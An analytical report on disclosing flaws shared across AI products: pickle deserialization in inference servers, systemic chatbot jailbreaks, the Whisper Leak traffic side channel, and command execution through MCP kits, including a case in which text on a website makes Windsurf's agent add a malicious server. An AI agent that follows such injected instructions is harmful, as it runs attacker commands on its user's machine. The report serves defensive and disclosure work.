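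In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another unpatched vulnerability. The maintainers had started to replace pickle with msgpack, but the setting that allows pickle was still on by default. Two weeks later, on 30 July, CERT/CC disclosed six more vulnerabilities after attempts at coordination failed. One of them lets an attacker bypass SGLang's filter for dangerous pickled content, because the filter's list of forbidden items is incomplete.

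SGLang therefore had several published but unpatched vulnerabilities at the end of July 2026. The four notes do not mention ShadowMQ, so they do not show whether the maintainers finished repairing the file adapted from vLLM. They suggest that repairing it alone would have achieved little, because the same mistake occurred in many other parts of the program.

Oligo described Sarathi-Serve as still vulnerable in November 2025, and there seems to be no later public report on it. Microsoft built it for research, and it may have few users outside universities. Oligo lists its flaw among the known ones that have no CVE identifier, so a company that runs Sarathi-Serve would get no warning from the usual databases.

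### How severe were the vulnerabilities?

Oligo calls the vulnerabilities critical, which means a score of at least 9 on the usual 0-to-10 scale. None of the scores in the four CVE records is that high.

| Project and CVE | Score in the CVE record | Other ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack, CVE-2024-50050 | 6.3, medium (CISA) | 9.8 and 9.3, critical (Snyk, on two versions of the scale) |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-30165 | 8.0, high (the project's advisory) | None cited by Oligo |
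| TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | 8.8, high (NVIDIA) | 9.3, critical (NVD, according to Oligo) |
| Modular Max Server, CVE-2025-60455 | 8.4, high (CISA) | Critical (GitHub) |

Two of Oligo's attributions do not match the records. Oligo attributes the 6.3 score for Llama Stack to Meta, but in the record reproduced by GCVE (2024) the score comes from CISA. It also attributes a 9.3 score for TensorRT-LLM to NVD, but GCVE's copy of that record (2025) contains only NVIDIA's score of 8.8 and lists NVD's analysis as pending. *ShadowMQ* (Underhill, 2025), a trade press article, repeated the 9.3 score and the claim that vLLM had resolved the problem.

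CISA scored the Llama Stack flaw 6.3 because it assumed that an attacker needs some kind of account and that the damage to the secrecy of data, the integrity of data and the availability of the service would each be low. Under the published formula, changing all three kinds of damage to high raises the score to 8.8. If the attacker also needs no account, the score rises to 9.8, which is what the security company Snyk gave.

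CISA's low estimate of the damage is hard to defend, because an attacker who can run any command on a server can usually read its data and shut it down. In the same entry, CISA rated the technical impact as "total". GitHub's rating of the Modular flaw, listed in OSV's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability* (2025), seems too high by comparison, because the flaw requires an experimental option.

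If a company repairs critical flaws within a week and medium ones within three months, its deadline for fixing Llama Stack depends on whether it uses Snyk's score or CISA's. Giving related flaws different scores also makes it harder to notice the connection.

### The cost of fixing one project at a time

Once Meta released its fix, anyone could see what it had changed. According to the CVE record published two weeks later, Llama Stack had used pickle to communicate over network connections and now used JSON. An attacker could have searched the published code of other inference servers for the same use of pickle. NVIDIA published its bulletin 201 days after Meta's fix, and vLLM published its advisory 208 days after it. For almost seven months, Meta's fix revealed a weakness that was still present in the other projects.

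In Oligo's defence, it could not warn those projects before it knew they were affected. Oligo writes that it only had a feeling that the problem was more widespread when Meta released the fix. Delaying the fix until someone had searched every inference server would have kept Llama Stack's users exposed, possibly for no benefit. Meta also develops Llama Stack in public, so it could not easily have given users the fix while hiding the flaw.

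This explains why Meta fixed its code first, but not why the others took so long. In its first article, which covered only Llama Stack, Oligo already said that several AI frameworks used pyzmq in the same unsafe way. It promised further articles about them and included the code for an attack, which gave attackers a much better hint than Meta's fix did. Oligo gives the date of its report only for Meta. If it told NVIDIA and vLLM in autumn 2024, those projects were slow to act, but if it told them the following spring, Oligo caused much of the delay.

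Other people could find these flaws too. On 20 March 2025, OSV listed the vLLM flaw mentioned above, with a score of 9.8. It seems closely related to the one in vLLM's May advisory, which scored 8.0. GitLab's *CVE-2024-9053* (2025) describes another case of unsafe unpacking in vLLM, also published on 20 March. Someone had reported it through the bounty site huntr, probably in 2024, since its identifier dates from that year.

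These reports weaken the claim that Meta's fix gave attackers the idea, because some researchers may already have been looking at vLLM. But they also make it less likely that waiting was safe. The seven-month delay put users at risk, though there is no known case of an attacker taking advantage of it. CISA marked both the TensorRT-LLM and vLLM records as having no known exploitation when they appeared in May 2025, but it would not hear of every attack.

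As soon as Meta confirmed the report, a coordinator could have looked for related projects and asked them to work on fixes at the same time. Oligo's accounts do not mention a coordinator. Meta needed only eleven days for its fix, although the vLLM maintainers considered theirs much more invasive. SGLang's silence in 2026 suggests that at least one project might have missed any shared deadline, and the others would then have had to publish without it.

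### How soon attackers use an advisory

A case from April 2026 illustrates how quickly attackers can act. LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, let users supply the web address of an image for a model to process. It did not check the address, so a user could make the server request pages on the operator's internal network. The flaw differs from ShadowMQ but affects the same kind of program.

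GitHub published an advisory in its main database at 15:04 UTC on 21 April. The security company Sysdig then set up a decoy server running the vulnerable version. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), the first attack came at 03:35 the next morning, 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, first trying to obtain the server's cloud credentials and then looking for databases and other services on the machine. Sysdig knew of no public attack code at the time, but the advisory named the affected file and described the missing check.

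The interval is longer if counted from 18 April, when LMDeploy's maintainers published the advisory on their own project page, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig leaves out this earlier notice because people have to watch an individual project to see it, though a determined attacker might do that. Sysdig also sells protection against these attacks, and its figure comes from a single attacker and a single decoy. The decoy did not exist before GitHub's advisory, so Sysdig can't rule out earlier attacks on other servers.

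Even three and a half days is much shorter than the 201 days between Meta's fix and NVIDIA's bulletin. The comparison is not exact, because LMDeploy's attacker had a description of the flaw in that program, while someone reading about Llama Stack would first have had to find the same flaw in other programs. Sysdig argues that language models can now turn a detailed advisory into a working attack, and these models could presumably help with that search as well.

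### Would component lists have found the copies?

A company that has a software bill of materials, which lists the components in its software, can use a scanner to compare the list with each new CVE. This works for Llama Stack, since the CVE record names the product and the fix has a version number. The scanner would not have found the copied code. SGLang's programmers had pasted a file from vLLM into their project, which does not make vLLM a component of SGLang. The record for vLLM's flaw names only vLLM as affected, so a company running SGLang would have received no alert.

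Oligo also claims that this kind of scanning misses such flaws. It has a commercial reason to say so, because its own product monitors programs as they run, but the claim seems correct for the period before each project had its own CVE. Pickle comes with Python, so a component list would not normally mention it separately. Pyzmq would appear on the list, but its function worked as its maintainer intended, and the CVE records attribute the flaw to the projects that misused it.

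Even when a flawed project has a CVE record, a scanner may miss it. Modular's record originally listed only "n/a" for the vendor and product, so a scanner that relied on those fields would have found no match until NVD added the product name.

Component lists could still have helped a coordinator decide where to look. A list of AI projects that use pyzmq would have included many safe ones, but the coordinator could then have searched their code for pickle and for comments such as "Adapted from vLLM". Tools that compare code could have found copies without such a comment.

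LMDeploy would have been a good project to include in such a search. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-76850*, someone reported on 29 July 2026 that LMDeploy also used `recv_pyobj`. An attacker could tell the server which address to connect to, and the server would unpickle whatever that address sent back. LMDeploy was not among the six projects in Oligo's account, and the report came more than 21 months after Meta removed the same function from Llama Stack.

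## Flaws shared by competing chatbots: a CERT/CC notice and a privacy leak

Copied code sometimes leaves a trace, such as the comment naming vLLM in SGLang's file. Competing chatbots can share a flaw without such a trace, because their developers train them or send their replies over the internet in similar ways. In 2025, CERT/CC and Microsoft each coordinated the disclosure of one such flaw. Both flaws affected hosted services, which only the provider can repair.

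### The CERT/CC note of April 2025

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that block such requests or the replies to them. An input that gets past these safeguards is a jailbreak. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, published 25 April 2025) describes how nearly identical inputs got past the safeguards of up to eight services.

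| Company and service | When CERT/CC told it | Days before publication | Status for the first jailbreak | Statement in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Mistral AI, OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected | Dated 27 March |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | None |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | None |
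| Microsoft (Copilot) | Not in the vendor table | – | – | – |

Five companies had slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45 days' notice before publication. Meta had a week less, and X had less than half as long. CERT/CC doesn't explain why it notified Meta and X later. It may have learned only later that their services were affected, or had trouble finding the right contact. It lists Grok under X, the social network, although xAI develops the model.

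DeepSeek's reply suggests that the example it received included what looked like the model's internal settings. DeepSeek said the model had made these up, so no information had leaked. It considered this a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving the model's protections. DeepSeek did not deny that its safeguards could fail, but the note gives its status as "Not Affected". The text of the same note lists DeepSeek among the affected services.

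This contradiction matters more in the version of the note for automated tools. CERT/CC supports only two statuses there, affected and not affected, which presumably explains why the six companies marked "Unknown" are missing. That leaves only DeepSeek, listed as not affected, so a customer whose software reads this version would find no affected vendor. Searching by CVE identifier wouldn't help either, because CERT/CC recorded none for this case. It also recorded no severity score, but in the text it calls the jailbreaks low in severity on their own and considers the risk higher because they work on so many services.

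The record reliably shows when CERT/CC contacted seven companies, but it is weak evidence of what they did next. CERT/CC writes that various affected vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the record includes only DeepSeek's statement, which mentions no specific change.

However, the empty entries don't prove that the other companies ignored the warning. CERT/CC's January note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), quotes an OpenAI spokesperson and reports that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw. Yet its vendor table lists OpenAI as "Unknown", with no statement received. Companies may have replied outside the platform in the April case too, and Microsoft may have received a warning that the table omits.

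The April note also leaves out the model versions, the dates of any tests and how often the inputs worked. Someone who tried the same inputs in May without success could not have known whether the company had fixed the flaw or changed the model for another reason, or whether the inputs would have worked on the next attempt. CERT/CC last revised the note four days after publication, when six of the seven companies were still marked "Unknown".

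### Whisper Leak: what encrypted traffic reveals

Chatbots usually send a reply as the model writes it, in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words). Encryption hides the text but adds the same small amount to the length of every message, so someone watching the connection can see roughly how long each piece is and when it was sent. This person could work for an internet provider or a government, or be using the same café Wi-Fi.

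In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both of Microsoft, tested whether these lengths and pauses reveal what a user is asking about. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Then they trained programs called classifiers to pick out the conversations about money laundering. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the test used wording that was not in the training data.

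The score in the table below summarises precision across all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%.

| Provider | Highest score for any of its models | Fix reported by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100.0% | September |
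| Microsoft | 99.9% | October |
| xAI | 99.9% | August |
| Groq | 99.7% | None |
| DeepSeek | 99.4% | None |
| Alibaba | 99.1% | None |
| OpenAI | 98.9% | August |
| Lambda | 97.8% | None |
| Anthropic | 91.2% | None |
| Google | 84.0% | None |
| Amazon | 77.5% | None |

McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but their detailed results show only 13 at 98% or more.

For surveillance, false alarms matter more than this score, because few conversations are about any one topic. The researchers therefore assumed 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering without any false alarms. Microsoft's own account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), concludes that a government agency or internet provider could reliably identify people who ask about sensitive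 topics.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The published percentages are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. A classifier that flags none of them has an estimated precision of 100%. Flagging just one would imply about four false alarms in 10,000 conversations and lower the estimated precision at that level of recall to about 4.5%. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading.

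But a real attacker might do better than the researchers did. The attack improved when they trained it on more data, and someone who watched the same user for weeks could combine evidence from many conversations.

### Who repaired Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025, with help from Microsoft's Security Response Center, and published in November. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes. Some other providers had declined to, and several never responded despite repeated attempts to reach them. The paper doesn't name the providers that declined or didn't respond. Microsoft's account leaves out the refusals and calls the four fixes an "industry-wide response".

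Even the number of companies contacted is unclear. The paper gives it as 28 providers, but the experiment tested 28 models from 11 providers. The researchers thank Meta, which hosted none of the tested models but developed the Llama models that Groq and Lambda offered. Microsoft probably contacted some developers as well as the companies that host their models.

Some of the refusals may have been reasonable. Google and Anthropic already sent several tokens at a time, which hides the length of each one, and Amazon's models scored lowest without any known fix. But Alibaba also grouped its tokens, and one of its models still scored 99.1%. Customers can't judge whether a refusal made sense without knowing which company refused and why.

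Microsoft had found the flaw, coordinated its disclosure and needed to fix it in its own service. These roles probably helped it reach security teams at rival companies. They also let Microsoft control the publication date, and its own fix was the last of the four. Had CERT/CC coordinated instead, it would have had no product to protect and would normally have published a status for each vendor, although the April note shows how little such a status can mean.

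OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a defence that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had adopted more than a year earlier. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues showed that token lengths could help an eavesdropper reconstruct a chatbot's replies, and in March of that year Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each piece of a reply. As with Meta's repair of Llama Stack, one company's public fix did not promptly lead the others to check their own systems.

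### What a fix means in a hosted service

OpenAI fixed Whisper Leak for all its users at once by adding a field called "obfuscation" to its streamed replies and filling it with random text of varying length. Microsoft copied this, and Mistral added a similar field.

Such a fix protects only people who use the model through the host that applied it. DeepSeek's R1 model leaked almost equally on DeepSeek's own service and on Microsoft's, with scores of 99.4% and 99.9%, but Microsoft's padding doesn't protect people who use R1 through DeepSeek.

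A fix may also reduce a flaw without removing it. In a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service, padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk too small to matter in practice. This is plausible, because the attack scored a similar 93.4% against the same model without padding in the main experiment. There, if an eavesdropper had tried to find a tenth of the relevant conversations, only an estimated 2.3% of the conversations flagged would have been relevant.

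The size of the improvement is less certain. The same kind of classifier, using the same types of data on lengths and timing, scored 91.3% against the unpadded model in the main experiment and 97.5% in the later test. That 6.2-point difference between the two rounds of data collection was larger than the effect of the padding.

Providers have other options, but none tested so far stops the attack completely. Sending five tokens at a time lowered the attack's score against GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's service from 98.2% to 94.8%, but worked much better for most of the other models tested. Mixing in fake messages lowered the GPT-4o mini score from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

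Outsiders can at least check for padding, because the extra field is visible in the replies. Microsoft also published the attack code, so anyone can repeat the measurements. The only fix Microsoft claims to have directly verified is its own.

A repair to a model's safeguards is harder to see. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that developers can change the model itself, for instance by training it to refuse, or add external tools such as classifiers. From outside, both kinds of repair look like a refusal. A later update could also undo the repair without anyone outside the company noticing.

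A provider can stop a reported jailbreak by making its filters stricter, but its customers then lose some legitimate uses. Anthropic says the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model block some harmless cybersecurity requests along with dangerous ones because it deliberately set them to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. A company's claim to have "fixed" a jailbreak would be more useful if it included the date of the change and the results of the same test before and after it.

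### Is unwanted model behaviour a vulnerability?

CERT/CC called the ChatGPT jailbreak of January 2025 a vulnerability, and DeepSeek rejected a similar label two months later. This label can determine which team at a company reads a report, whether the researcher gets paid and whether anyone thinks of warning other companies.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers should handle jailbreaks much as software companies handle vulnerabilities. They say that a developer can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it, and that some defences block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The developer therefore needs a private warning and time to fix the flaw before publication, as it would with a bug in its code. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

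Their argument applies especially to flaws that several companies share. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreak reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether the confidentiality agreements let a researcher tell a second developer whose model has the same weakness. They want the agreements to explicitly allow this. Reporting without an agreement can also fail. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that worked for a wide range of dangerous requests and received only an automated reply.

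The main counterargument is that there may be nothing specific to repair. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its security bug bounty because safety problems in models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google takes a similar view, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that these models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, which makes their weaknesses harder to identify precisely. A developer can train a model to refuse one phrasing of a request and still not know whether it will refuse another.

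Another objection is that users can't see which version of a hosted model they have, and the same input may work once and fail the next time, so a researcher and a developer can honestly disagree about whether a flaw exists. An article that techUK (2025) published for its members in the British technology industry argues that the CVE process suits static code and won't work for AI threats.

These practical objections are too broad, because they also apply to Whisper Leak, which four companies repaired. Users can't check a version number for that flaw either, and the attack produces only probabilities.

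OpenAI has also found a way to deal with varying results. In March 2026, it opened a second bounty programme for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Among other problems, it accepts text from an attacker that takes control of a user's AI agent, provided that the attack works at least half the time. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. An attack that works 10% of the time wouldn't qualify, but it would succeed about 100 times if an attacker tried it on 1,000 people's agents.

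The lack of a specific repair is a more serious problem. If a developer can block one jailbreak but not the hundred others that researchers could easily find, keeping the first one secret for 45 days achieves little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of widely applicable jailbreaks in two of four leading models. They use this finding to argue for better reporting, but it also suggests that fixing jailbreaks one by one could go on indefinitely. Their proposal works only if developers can learn from one report how to block many related attacks.

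This is a reason to keep some embargoes short, but it doesn't justify leaving competitors uninformed. A company that can't fully fix a flaw can still watch for people exploiting it or restrict the feature that makes it dangerous. Private warnings to several developers therefore seem worthwhile for serious jailbreaks, even if a CVE record would be a poor way to describe those jailbreaks.

### The dispute over severity

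Someone still has to decide which jailbreaks are serious, and a disagreement about this in June 2026 led to a model's withdrawal from public use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. CNAS (2026) reports that within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic neither fixed the flaw immediately nor took the model offline, so the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic then closed all public access.

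Anthropic described the problem as a potential narrow jailbreak. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the jailbreak let the model write demonstrations of how to exploit software flaws. Security teams often use such demonstrations too. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and said the prompts were designed to support defensive work.

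In July, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that it had developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from 0 to 4 and depend on four factors:

- how much the jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort and skill it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could discover it

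If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond what existing tools can do, the level is 0 regardless of the other factors. The level can therefore change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a widespread software vulnerability from 2021. In December of that year, the jailbreak would have been serious if no other tool could find the vulnerability. Every scanner can find it today, so the level would be 0.

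Anthropic may raise the level if no fix for a jailbreak is expected soon, whereas OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its bounty programme on the grounds that they lack a specific fix. Anthropic's position seems more sensible for deciding whom to warn, because users and other developers need more help when the provider can't solve the problem. However, Anthropic's scale does not count how many other companies' models have the same weakness, which CERT/CC treated as the main reason for concern in its April 2025 note.

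### The British approach

The NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, largely avoid the argument about labels. They use the term "safeguard bypass" and ask which parts of ordinary vulnerability disclosure would help. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* describes the work as a joint effort with the NCSC to explore how far cybersecurity methods can reduce the risks of generative AI.

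Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* describes advice based on the NCSC's existing toolkit for vulnerability disclosure and AISI's experience judging a public competition to attack AI agents. The advice covers bounty programmes, which offer rewards for safeguard bypasses, and disclosure programmes, which give people a way to report them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the advice. A developer should first look for weaknesses itself and deal with those it finds, then define what counts as a successful bypass so that participants know what to look for. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing conversations. The developer can then examine the exact conversation even if the same input fails the next time, which partly addresses the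 problem of varying results. Such details would also have made the CERT/CC note of April 2025 much easier to check.

The two agencies warn that sorting and managing the reports from these programmes could take considerable work, and that a developer needs sound basic security before inviting them. Running a programme does not automatically make a model safer. Companies have reason to prepare for many reports, since AISI's own tests found that every system was vulnerable to some kind of bypass and that the strength of the protections varied widely, according to Computer Weekly.

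The NCSC and AISI mostly advise on what one developer should do with the reports it receives. They leave open how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where the model is in use, and how companies could work together on attacks that carry over from one model to another. A developer could follow all the advice and still not know which competitors to warn or how much to tell them.

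## The Model Context Protocol: a flaw in what connects AI agents to other software

Products that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) all follow the same published standard, whereas rival chatbots can share a weakness without sharing any component. MCP specifies how an AI application calls outside tools and reads outside data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), MCP's official software kits now have more than 400 million downloads a month.

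In July 2025, a security company disclosed a serious flaw in a popular MCP connector. The maintainer had already fixed it with a single release. In April 2026, OX Security, which sells tools for checking code, reported that the official MCP kits left many products open to attack. Anthropic replied that this behaviour was expected, so each product's developers had to protect it themselves.

### Clients, servers and kits

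A program that offers tools or data through MCP is called a server. The furniture shop's chat assistant, for instance, could use one server to look up orders and another to pay refunds. According to the MCP documentation, the AI application creates a separate client, a small part of itself, for each server it connects to.

A local server runs on the same machine as the AI application. The client starts it by running a command, then exchanges messages with it over STDIO (standard input and output), which programs on one computer use to pass text to each other. A remote server runs elsewhere and typically serves many clients over the internet. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, writes that MCP's designers originally had in mind a single application, such as Claude Desktop, connected to a local server.

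The Linux Foundation now governs MCP, but Anthropic still maintains the official kits, according to Tom's Hardware. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification* (Reyes, 2026) names David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky as the lead maintainers. The kits contain ready-made code for clients and servers in Python, TypeScript, Java, Rust and other languages, so developers don't have to implement the specification themselves.

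Developers can therefore inherit a flaw by following the standard or using its official kits, whereas ShadowMQ spread in part because some programmers pasted code from another project. Products built on a faulty kit should be easier to find than products containing copied code, because a product's list of components would normally include the kit.

### mcp-remote: a flaw that one maintainer could fix

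Many early AI applications could connect only to local servers. A free program called mcp-remote let them use remote ones. The application starts mcp-remote as if it were a local server, and mcp-remote passes its messages to the remote server over the internet. By July 2025, mcp-remote had more than 437,000 downloads, according to RedGem's *Critical mcp-remote Vulnerability Enables Remote Code Execution, Impacting 437,000+ Downloads* (2025).

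*Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), by the security company JFrog, traces the flaw to the login step. A remote server that requires a login sends the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opens that address in the user's browser. But mcp-remote did not check that it had received an ordinary web address. On Windows, it opened the address through PowerShell, a tool for running commands, which would run any command hidden in the address. A malicious server could therefore take over the computer of anyone who connected to it. An attacker on the same local network could do the same if the user connected to a legitimate server without encryption. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could use the flaw to start programs but had little control over what they did.

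Glen Maddern, mcp-remote's main maintainer, fixed the flaw in version 0.1.16, and JFrog thanked him for acting promptly. JFrog, which can issue CVE identifiers itself, reserved CVE-2025-6514 on 23 June 2025 and published the record on 9 July, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025). On that day, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) listed no known exploitation. Users had to install the new version, but the makers of their AI applications didn't have to change anything.

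The flaw also involved software other than Maddern's program. JFrog's walk-through shows that code from the official TypeScript kit fetched the login address and passed it to mcp-remote, which passed it to a separate library for opening web pages. A check in the kit might have protected other programs that open login addresses in the same way. JFrog doesn't mention reporting the problem to the kit's maintainers or looking for such programs. Blaming mcp-remote alone was reasonable, since it controlled what happened to the address, but doing so also kept the case simple.

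### The OX Security report of 2026

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* examines how the official kits start a local MCP server. The kit runs a command supplied by the developer, then connects to the server that the command starts. If the command does something else, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run, according to the report.

This is harmless when the product's own developers write the command. But some products have a settings page where users can add MCP servers, and these products pass whatever a user enters to the kit. If such a product runs on a company's server, a stranger with access to the settings page can run commands on that server. OX first noticed this in GPT Researcher, a research tool, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*.

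Some products were vulnerable even though their developers had apparently tried to limit what users could do. Letta, a platform for building AI agents, offered only remote servers on its settings page, but its own server still accepted a request to start a local one. Flowise, another tool for building agents, allowed only certain commands, but OX got around this restriction by using an allowed command that could run other commands.

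Windsurf, an AI programming tool, runs on the user's computer. Its agent can edit the file that lists the user's MCP servers. OX showed that text on a malicious website could make the agent add a server to the list, and Windsurf then ran the command in the new entry without asking. Other programming tools, including Cursor and Claude Code, ask for at least one approval, although the user may not know what the change contains. In its main post, OX lists Cursor beside Windsurf under attacks that need no click, but says further down that only Windsurf had this problem.

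#### How many products were affected

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes 17 vulnerable products, three of them unnamed. Twelve have a CVE identifier.

| Product | CVE | Change listed by OX |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched according to the main post, but the advisory still lists all versions as affected |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Hosted service patched, but the advisory still lists the downloadable version 0.15.0 as affected |
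| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | A warning to users from version 0.72.0 |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | No fix named |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | No fix named, versions up to 4.10.0 affected |
| GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat, Windsurf | One each | None, only that OX had reported the flaw |
| Letta | None | Hosted service patched, but all downloadable versions still listed |
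| LangFlow | None | None |
| Three unnamed products | None | None |

OX's larger figures are much less certain. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* cites more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations, but doesn't explain how OX got from one number to the other. The 150 million downloads in the title are not a count of vulnerable products, because many developers who use a kit never let anyone else choose the command. The best evidence is that OX ran commands on six live services with real users.

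Some press coverage went further. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* says that any team using an AI agent with the default STDIO connection is exposed. That is too broad, since an attacker also needs some way to influence the command. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite also considers the finding narrower than its headline suggests, though Smimite's company used the report as a reason to audit its own MCP server.

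OX also placed a harmless test entry in 9 of 11 online directories of MCP servers. This shows how easily an attacker could offer a malicious server for download. But that is a different problem, because installing a malicious program is dangerous however carefully the kit handles commands.

#### Who knew, and who refused

OX says it made more than 30 private reports. It gives dates for only one of them, to LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications. OX reported the flaw on 11 January 2026 and tried repeatedly to reach the maintainers, who acknowledged it on 18 March, 66 days later. OX had found more than 915 LangFlow installations open to the internet.

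OX's advisory also lists 13 projects whose maintainers rejected its report, including Anthropic's MCP kits and Claude Code, Google's Gemini-CLI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, and software from Amazon and NVIDIA. Some maintainers said their product is meant to let users run code. Others said developers who build on their software must secure their own products. Still others said the commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps them away from other users' data. OX accepts the last point but notes that an attacker could still use the computing power for free.

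### Anthropic's answer

OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the kits. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected", the only word OX quotes directly. In OX's paraphrase, Anthropic considers the current way of starting servers a secure default and holds each developer responsible for checking what users enter. Anthropic did not object when OX said it would publish.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* supports this account of the maintainers' position. It states that a malicious local server can already run any code "by virtue of being run", and that the STDIO connection "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to isolate a local server has to do so separately. The published summary of the policy discusses attacks between a client and its server. It does not discuss a stranger who fills in a form on a website, but the same reasoning, that starting a program means trusting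 it, would apply.

After OX's first report, Anthropic changed its security policy to recommend caution with STDIO connections, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog lists stricter authorization among the main changes in the July 2026 specification, but nothing about how local servers start.

### Should the kit or the product prevent this?

The maintainers' best argument is that the kit receives a command without any information about who wrote it. A programmer who adds a server on her own laptop could run the same command without MCP, so blocking it would protect nobody. On a public website the same command could be an attack, and only the product's developers know which situation they are in. LangChain, whose widely used software connects AI applications to MCP, similarly told OX that application authors must check input from untrusted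 sources. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, says the core of the maintainers' case is that a universal standard should be flexible and not limit what developers can build.

Windsurf is a difficult case for this argument because the programmer owned the computer but the command came from a website. AI agents read text by strangers and can act on it, so it's no longer safe to assume that a command on someone's laptop reflects what they want. Cursor replied that a user must click to accept the change, which protects the user only if they read and understand it.

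The number of products with the same mistake is another reason to blame the kits. When more than a dozen teams misuse a function in the same way, the function's design probably makes that mistake easy. Flowise's developers knew about the risk, and their protection still failed. MCP's designers also originally had a single desktop application in mind, which is very different from a public website.

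OX proposed two changes to the kits. Developers could list the allowed commands in advance and limit users to that list, or the kit could block commands unless the developer turned on an option with "unsafe" in its name. Neither would change the messages that clients and servers exchange, even though OX says the problem is in the protocol.

Such a change would not instantly protect every product built on the kits, although OX claims it would. Each product's developers would have to install the new version of the kit, and users would have to update the product. A developer whose settings page stopped working might switch on the unsafe option. A list of allowed commands could also fail, as Flowise's did, unless it specified the whole command and not only the name of the program.

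Even so, the unsafe option seems worth adding. Careful developers would have to write only one more line of code, and others would have to think about where the command comes from. Security teams could also search for the option, which is much easier than tracing user input through a whole program. Existing products would still need their own fixes. The project's Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group is a natural place to settle the question, because it works with the kits' maintainers on security defaults for all the kits.

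### Whom a reporter has to notify

If the flaw is in the kit, the reporter can start with one private report to its maintainers. Under the Model Context Protocol policy, the maintainers check whether the other official kits have the same flaw, then try to release all the fixes and notices together. They report mistakes in the specification to the people who maintain it. FIRST recommends these steps for peer vendors, and the ShadowMQ disclosure lacked them.

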